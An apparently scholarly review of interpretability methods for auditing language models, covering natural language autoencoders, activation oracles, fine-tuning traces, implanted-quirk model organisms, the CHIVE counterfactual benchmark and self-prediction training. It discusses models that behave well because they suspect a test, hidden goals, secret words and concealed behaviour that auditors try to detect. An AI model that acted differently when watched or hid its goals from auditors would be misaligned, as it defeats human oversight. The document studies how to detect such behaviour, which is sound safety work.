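In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the difficulty would remain even if every claim about the text were correct. They imagine an explanation claiming that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. Mentioning those words might be enough to identify the activation. If so, the explanation would score just as well without the claim about softening bad news. A false claim about the state's purpose would lower the score only if its wording moved the rebuilt activation further from the original.

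They contrast this with causal intervention. Earlier researchers proposed that Claude Haiku 3.5 finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by first representing Texas. When those researchers replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The experiment could have shown that the explanation was wrong.

This argument is correct about the reconstruction score, and the evidence supports a stronger conclusion. Šekrst and Geld accept that a good score can support the part of an explanation that identifies the activation. But Zhang and Turner's NLA scored almost as well as a normal one while making hardly any plausible claims about the text, and in Dingeto's audit the score rarely depended on a specific claim. So a good score doesn't confirm the individual claims that identify the activation either.

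Editing an explanation can change what the model does. When a system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward and the user asked for an odd number, Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one activation. They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and added a multiple of the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. This made odd answers more common and had more effect than adding a random direction. A similar edit changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" about half the time.

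Šekrst and Geld respond that the intervention, not the reconstruction score, confirmed the connection. They add that the edit may work like an extra instruction in the prompt, in which case it wouldn't show that the original state was a belief about rewards. Both points seem right. The example with numbers is also fragile, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

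Their objection to the tests of evaluation awareness is harder to assess. A state that only registered artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would also be more active in tests than in real use, and less active after prompts were rewritten to be more realistic. On one coding benchmark, the explanations sometimes named the benchmark, so the model does recognise formats. Steering is harder to explain this way, because the prompt stays the same. However, the researchers calculated the steering direction from prompts that mentioned testing, so steering may have added the topic of testing without changing any belief.

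The argument is less convincing about the usefulness of NLAs than about the score. An explanation can be true even if the training signal doesn't reward truth, as when explanations correctly linked the Haiku model's habits to reward-model bias. Šekrst and Geld say that independent checks are missing for hidden goals and unspoken suspicions, the cases where auditors most need them. Those checks are difficult, but some are possible, because a claim about a suspicion or goal implies something about behaviour. For instance, if a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its behaviour should change when researchers suppress the suspicion. Šekrst and Geld also propose editing the part of an explanation about a state's role and steering the model with the difference.

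Sometimes other evidence also supports the cause that an explanation suggests. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Explanations referred to that language long before the model used it, and described the user as though they were secretly a native speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

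### Rewarding more than the average

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the kind of reconstruction the reward measures. Many activations may fit the same explanation, but the reconstructor produces only one. Its best guess points in the direction of their average, so information that leaves the average unchanged does not affect the reward.

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The explanation "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities. But right and left average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the explanation doesn't make the best single guess more accurate and receives no credit.

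Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation:

x = a h + b ε, with a² + b² = 1

Here ε is random noise, and the reconstructor has to work out what it was. In the example, suppose the true direction is right, (1, 0), and the noisy copy, after division by a, is (0.55, 0.5). With noise of the size Lek and colleagues use in their illustration, the chances are about 51% for right and 44% for up. Knowing that the direction is horizontal raises the chance of right to over 95%. The explanation now improves the guess, so it earns a reward. Flow-NLA adds up the errors over many noise levels:

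reward = −½ × (squared error in predicting the noise, summed over noise levels)

The table compares it with standard NLA training on the same models. "Unsupported" includes claims that the text contradicts. Accuracy is how often a language model correctly answers questions about the text from the explanation alone.

| Target model | Training | Unsupported claims | Accuracy | Writing defects per explanation |
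|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Standard | 83.7% | 79.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 80.3% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Standard | 77.8% | 84.2% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 83.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | Standard | 81.3% | 77.5% | 1.50 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 78.4% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA made explanations more accurate without making them less informative, but most claims were still unsupported. Under Flow-NLA, the rate of unsupported claims stayed near or below its level after the warm start, whereas standard training raised it by up to 11 percentage points. The new reward therefore mainly prevents explanations from getting worse. It still favours any wording that predicts the activation, which Lek and colleagues note can be false.

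### Rewarding accuracy, and when to stop training

Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA for 500 iterations in the standard way, then for another 50 with an extra reward for accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 assigned this reward by checking each explanation against the text and several possible continuations. The NLA's claims about the text became substantially more accurate. The main drawback was that it became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had injected into the target model.

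Using this reward throughout training made the explanations vague. For an announcement about a Korean language programme, the standard NLA invented links to universities in Berkeley and Chicago. The NLA with the extra reward described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation", which was safer but less informative. The judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it could not check them, so the extra reward does not directly improve the claims that worry Šekrst and Geld.

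In Bazzani and Mossing's improved recipe, the verbalizer also receives activations from 28 layers instead of one, and a weighted average of activations from earlier tokens. The extra layers address the problem that arose in the Haiku audit. For six models with secret words, the standard NLA found the word more reliably from an early layer than from the layer it had trained on. The improved NLA did better than the standard one on most of their evaluations. The exceptions included guessing a blogger's age and deciding whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about how a model would have behaved under other conditions, and cite separate work in which NLAs did not help to predict this.

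Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims, but it learned to restructure its sentences in ways that raised the reward, and an independent audit found no improvement. Dingeto got better results by training the target model with an extra objective that keeps chosen facts easy to read from its activations. On the artificial stories, new NLAs then reported those facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia 160M, 44% of the words an NLA named were in the text, up from 6%. The objective protects only facts chosen in advance, and developers have to build it into the model's training.

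Longer training doesn't reliably make an NLA more useful to an auditor. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 runs with four recipes, and every score they tracked improved during the first 100 iterations. After that, scores for finding secret words and injected concepts mostly kept rising, and reconstruction kept improving. But explanations became worse at revealing a book's period and at naming the method behind a maths answer the model gave without written reasoning.

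One possible reason is that an explanation's limited space goes to whatever helps reconstruction most, which may just be the text itself. In one experiment, a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that read 12 neighbouring activations reached about 0.8, but it copied an average of 11 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with about three for the standard NLA. Auditors who choose an NLA by its FVE may therefore pick one that repeats more of the text and reveals less about the model.

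## Predicting natural behaviour rather than implanted behaviour

The strongest evidence that oracles and NLAs can reveal hidden information comes from model organisms, which are models with behaviours that researchers implanted and so know in advance. But auditors want to use these tools on ordinary models, and a behaviour implanted with a small, uniform dataset may be much easier to find than one that emerged from a developer's full training.

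### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested how easy such habits are to find. They took 33 models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, that had each received further training on a single topic or behaviour, and compared them with the originals:

1. Run both versions on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning.
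2. At each of the first five token positions, subtract the original's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences over all the texts.
3. Turn each average into a list of likely words with Patchscopes, or add a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations and let the model write.

The results often revealed the topic of the fine-tuning. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, and its top words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Another had learned false facts about baking. When the researchers steered it with the average difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to describe how to bake cakes.

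An investigating agent based on GPT-5 received these results and could send five prompts to both versions of each model. It identified at least the general topic for 91% of the fine-tuned models, compared with 39% for an agent that could send 50 prompts but had no access to the activations.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing baking regardless of what it is reading. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the original model's value. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary text. In the third, fine-tuning had changed the activations so much that replacing almost any part of them made its predictions somewhat worse.

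Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary text removed most of the trace, and the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5. But the models, especially a small Llama, also learned the false facts less well. The broad training that turns a base model into a chat model left little or no trace. A tool that succeeds on narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore be detecting something that natural habits lack. This objection applies less to the secret-word audit of activation oracles than to most, because those models were trained mainly on ordinary chat.

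### One behaviour implanted in many ways

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that mixing in ordinary data often made no difference to how realistic implanted behaviours were. They trained 61 models, each with about 1 billion parameters, to show one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in any military discussion.

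The researchers implanted each quirk in seven ways. In six of these, they trained a finished model further on example conversations, synthetic documents or pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh, meant to be more realistic, put the quirk into less than 2.5% of the preference data that OLMo's developers had used in its original training. The researchers also made 96 "students" by training each one on the answers of a model that already had the quirk or one they had told to act it out.

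A model might be easier to audit simply because it shows its quirk more often. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training until nearly all versions of a quirk appeared at similar rates, for example in about 30% of answers about cakes. The table shows how often an investigator identified the quirk from an activation oracle's descriptions of the difference between the quirky model and the original model.

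| How the model acquired its quirk | Success with the oracle |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Altered preference data in the original training | 10.8% |
| Learned from a teacher trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Learned from a teacher trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Learned from a teacher trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

Students are harder to audit, possibly because they are never trained on the artificial text that taught their teachers the quirk. They learn it from the teachers' ordinary-looking answers.

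Adding unrelated data had inconsistent effects. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it substantially lowered the oracle's success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This conflicts with the results of Minder's group, who saw large reductions from much smaller amounts of unrelated data. The two groups used different models and quirks, and Minder's group did not match how often the behaviour appeared. Where data mixing weakened a model's belief in the false facts, that may explain some of the reduction in traces.

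The results also depended on the layer, as they had in the audit of Claude Haiku. A method called the logit lens, which converts activations directly into word probabilities, found almost nothing at layer 7 of OLMo's 16 layers but often did much better at layers 14 and 15. Steering revealed the preference for Italian food better from the middle layer, but the fixation on submarines better from later ones. The oracle's results often differed greatly between layers 7 and 14, with no clear pattern. The scores in the table come from the layer that worked best for each model, which an auditor could not know in advance.

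Changing the order of the training data made little difference, although the researchers checked this only for the cake quirk, which the tools rarely detected anyway. The experiments also don't show where natural habits fall in this range. A quirk learned from a teacher may be hard to find and still be unrealistic, and models this small can't show the more sophisticated behaviours that worry auditors. But a tool's score on one set of implanted behaviours is clearly a poor guide to its score on another, even when the visible behaviour is the same.

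### Explaining mistakes that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues looked for odd behaviour in ordinary models instead of implanting it, and found its causes by experiment. All four had helped develop activation oracles, and three had also worked on Anthropic's NLAs, so they had good reason to give these tools a fair test.

Their automated pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four stages:

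1. The target model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between users and chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time.
3. Opus proposes possible causes and tests each one by editing the prompt and collecting another 30 answers. A separate model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
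4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the explanation.

One case involves a function in animation code, randomNum(max, min). It multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down, and adds min. With inputs of 10 and 2, rounding down gives 0 to 9, so the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range, for example as 2 to 9.

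When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. With "upper" and "lower", it appeared in about 57%. Removing all the surrounding code or adding a comment that explained what the parameters really did made almost no difference. Gemma was apparently relying on the names "max" and "min" instead of the arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues mark answers only against the measured results of the edits, because the written explanations may be wrong or incomplete. For each behaviour, they write up to four claims that a particular edit would change its frequency by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They leave out anything in between so that sampling noise doesn't decide the label. Renaming the parameters made the error 83 points less frequent, so the claim about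 that edit is true. Removing the surrounding code changed the error's frequency by only about 6 points, so a claim about that edit would be false.

The false claims are hard to dismiss because each describes an edit that Opus considered promising enough to try. The researchers removed claims if the cause was vague, the edit changed several things at once, or they could not reproduce the result. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3 8B.

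### Three tools without uplift

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 reads a transcript and a claim, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. In the transcript-only baseline, Opus has no other help. In other runs, it can also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times, choosing what to ask the oracle or which tokens the other tools should read.

Opus may read the target model's activations but may not change them or edit the prompt. Running the edited prompt would reveal the answer, and changing activations could come close to doing so. The test therefore excludes steering and patching, even though researchers usually use them to confirm a causal explanation.

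None of the tools improved on the baseline for either target model. The table gives the AUC for claims about Gemma, including repeats with two other predictors.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

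Allowing more consultations or more tokens did not help. Running another Claude model overnight to try to improve each tool's prompts and settings did not help either. The result was also the same when the researchers put back the claims they had filtered out.

The predictor did use the tools' reports. In one case, a user pasted in code recovered from a compiled program, and Gemma wrongly explained an odd expression in it as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. Opus initially predicted that Gemma would give a different explanation if shown the expression alone. But the NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned optimisation and never mentioned recovered code, which suggested a memorised association. Opus then correctly predicted that Gemma would give the same explanation.

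In another case, Opus reached the right answer from the transcript alone but the wrong one when it also had the NLA's descriptions. A user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch usually set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference.

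These gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The tools tended to push Opus towards predicting that an edit would have no effect. With the NLA, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

### What the descriptions leave out

NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but almost never said that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model search the descriptions for explicit statements of the cause, and it found them for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every token, not just those Opus chose, raised the figure to 1.2%.

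Weaker hints were common, with at least one description supporting the proposed cause for 47% of true claims and 30% of false claims. These hints added almost nothing to a prediction based on the transcript, which suggests that the descriptions mostly repeated what a reader could already see there.

This helps to explain why the same tools do well on implanted behaviours. To find a secret word, an investigator can look for a concept that is active in the model but appears nowhere in the prompt. When Gemma misreads a function, everything relevant is in the prompt, and the hard part is working out which detail caused the mistake. The secret-word audit was good evidence about oracles because the word was absent from the prompt, but that also makes the audit a poor guide to how well the tools explain natural mistakes.

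Karvonen and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the failure. Activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case a tool would also need access to the weights or the circuit. Or the information may be there, but current tools don't report it or investigators don't know how to ask for it. Training the tools on CHIVE's data could test the second possibility. The results so far can't distinguish between these explanations.

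The test is a limited guide to real audits. Anyone who can run the model can test an edit directly, so nobody needs a tool for these questions. Some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit, so the highest achievable score is unknown. The test also covers only behaviour that an edit to the prompt can explain, whereas auditors use NLAs to look for things like a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested.

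The researchers see the failure as a bad sign for those harder cases. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because a tool has little to add when the transcript already reveals a lot, and could add more when a model conceals something. They did run one relevant check on a version of Qwen that reasons in writing before it answers. When they kept only the claims that the transcript-only predictor was unsure about, the tools still did not improve predictions.

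### Hypotheses that a reader could have guessed

A common defence of interpretability tools is that they are meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test in other ways. The paper that introduced NLAs contains some of the few published examples of a tool doing this, including one about Claude's unexpected answers in Russian.

Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour in four of these cases to two older Claude models and asked for their five best guesses at its cause. Both models had finished training before the NLA paper appeared. For both models in every case, the published explanation was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. For the switch into Russian, Opus 4.1 succeeded in all ten attempts and Opus 4.5 in six.

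They conclude that deciding which hypothesis is right matters more than thinking of one, at least when the behaviour is already known. There were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have influenced what they included. A tool's output can also support one guess over the others, as the NLA's early references to Russian did. The argument doesn't apply when nobody has noticed the behaviour yet. An auditor who scans thousands of transcripts for strange NLA descriptions has no behaviour to describe to another model.

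### Training a model to predict itself

A model may be able to learn to predict how it would respond to an edited prompt, even if outside tools can't. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on claims about their own behaviour. After one of its own answers, the model reads a claim that some edit would have changed the behaviour, and it replies "yes" or "no". They trained Qwen3 8B on about 37,000 claims from investigations by Opus. Qwen3 8B might simply have been learning from a stronger model, so the researchers also had the much larger Qwen3.5 397B investigate itself, and trained it on about 40,000 of the resulting claims.

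They then tested both models on planted hints, which the training had not included. Some prompts asked whether a person in a story had behaved badly and included the user's own opinion. Others were exam questions with a cue such as a professor's suggested answer. The model had to say whether its answer would change without the hint. "Detected" is the share of influential hints that it recognised, and "false alarms" is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly called influential.

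| Predictor | Opinions: detected | Opinions: false alarms | Exam cues: detected | Exam cues: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, before training | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3 8B, after training | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8, judging Qwen3 8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, before training | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, after training | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
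| Opus 4.8, judging Qwen3.5 397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

Before training, the smaller model said "yes" to almost everything and the larger one usually said "no". Training improved both, though the larger one still tended to say "no". Its AUC was better than you would expect from its answers, because it usually gave "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was right than when it was wrong.

Training also helped on new claims, including claims from transcripts produced by PETRI, an automated tool that puts models through scenarios designed to reveal bad behaviour. This is an advance, because earlier training on planted hints had usually generalised only to other kinds of hint. But the trained models did only about as well as Opus, a capable model that saw only the transcript. Their AUCs were within 0.03 of Opus's on every set.

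A model that could explain its behaviour would be more useful to auditors, since the explanation might name a cause that nobody had considered. Training the models to write such explanations worked less well. The larger model became better at reporting when a hint had influenced it, but the smaller one did not. On other behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak readers predict what the model would do but misled strong ones, because the explanations' specific, confident claims were often wrong.

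### Self-knowledge or knowledge of models in general

A model that predicts its own behaviour may have privileged access to its internal state, or it may just have learned what such models tend to do. Researchers usually distinguish these by training a second model on the same data to predict the first model's behaviour. If the first model has privileged access, it should predict its own behaviour better than the second model can.

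Karvonen and colleagues ran this test in both directions with Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 24,000 claims about each model. In both cases, the other model did as well as the model predicting itself.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. Belinda Li led this group, which is separate from the one that tested verbalizers on imaginary people. They trained models to answer three kinds of question: what a direction in activation space represents, how swapping in an activation from another prompt would change an output, and whether an answer would change without a hint. On the hint task, Qwen3 8B explained its own behaviour exactly right 83.4% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, explained Qwen's behaviour exactly right 58.1% of the time. The gap for swapped activations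 was smaller, at 64.0% against 54.1%.

Their results on directions suggest that similar activations matter more than being the same model. The earlier Llama 3 8B described Llama 3.1 8B's directions about as well as Llama 3.1 8B did itself. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B did worse, but improved when the researchers first trained a map between the two models' activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model's advantage in describing its own activations follows from the architecture and is not evidence of introspection in the psychological sense, because the model already works with those activations, while another model needs them translated. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites work in which models were no better at estimating their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is, than that of other models.

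This argument doesn't explain the hint task so easily, because the explaining model receives only text. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied that kind of task in more detail. Both Guo and Belinda Li worked on the two papers, so they are not independent. Training a model to explain itself can also change how it behaves, which makes the explanations in its training data out of date. The researchers limited this by minimising

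loss = error on the explanations + λ × (change in behaviour from the original model)

Suppose the original model answers A with a hint and B without it, and is then trained to explain that removing the hint would change the answer to B. If the trained model answers B in both cases, the correct explanation of its current behaviour is that removing the hint would not change the answer. A model that had only memorised facts about the original would still give the old explanation.

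When the old and new explanations differed, the trained model gave the one that matched its current behaviour 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. This happened only when λ was above zero; when it was zero, the explanations matched the original model better.

The researchers also swapped activations between prompts. Swaps that changed the model's answer tended to change its explanation in the same direction. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 for a model trained without the extra term. The model therefore seems to use much of the same computation to answer the question and to explain its answer.

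These findings may differ from CHIVE's because privileged access is fragile, as Karvonen and colleagues suggest. They point to an earlier study that found none on a hint task with a different pair of models. They also suggest that a model has to learn its general tendencies before privileged access can help it. This would take little data for a single kind of hint, but perhaps more than they had for thousands of different behaviours. The choice of models probably doesn't explain the difference, because both self-prediction tests compared Qwen3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B.

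Changes in behaviour during training are a less likely explanation. CHIVE's labels describe the original model, so a model whose behaviour had changed could be marked wrong for describing it accurately. But when the researchers added a penalty that kept Qwen's behaviour almost unchanged, its predictions didn't improve.

The length of the behaviour may matter as well. In Belinda Li's hint task, the behaviour is a single token, the letter of the chosen answer, which the model could work out while reading the question and then use in the explanation. CHIVE's claims concern features of answers up to 500 tokens long, and the model has to reply "yes" or "no" immediately, without writing the alternative answer first. The results of Guo and colleagues fit this account, since explanations followed current behaviour least closely for refusals, the only one of their three tasks in which the behaviour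 was a freely written reply. Researchers could test this account by comparing self-trained and cross-trained models on CHIVE claims about one-word answers.

Another approach is to explain changes in a model's weights. Belinda Li and colleagues cite work by Goel and colleagues, who trained a small set of added weights to describe in words how fine-tuning had changed a model. Such descriptions could supply some of the information that activations may lack. But researchers need fine-tuned models whose changes they already know to train or check such a method, so the problem of implanted behaviours remains.
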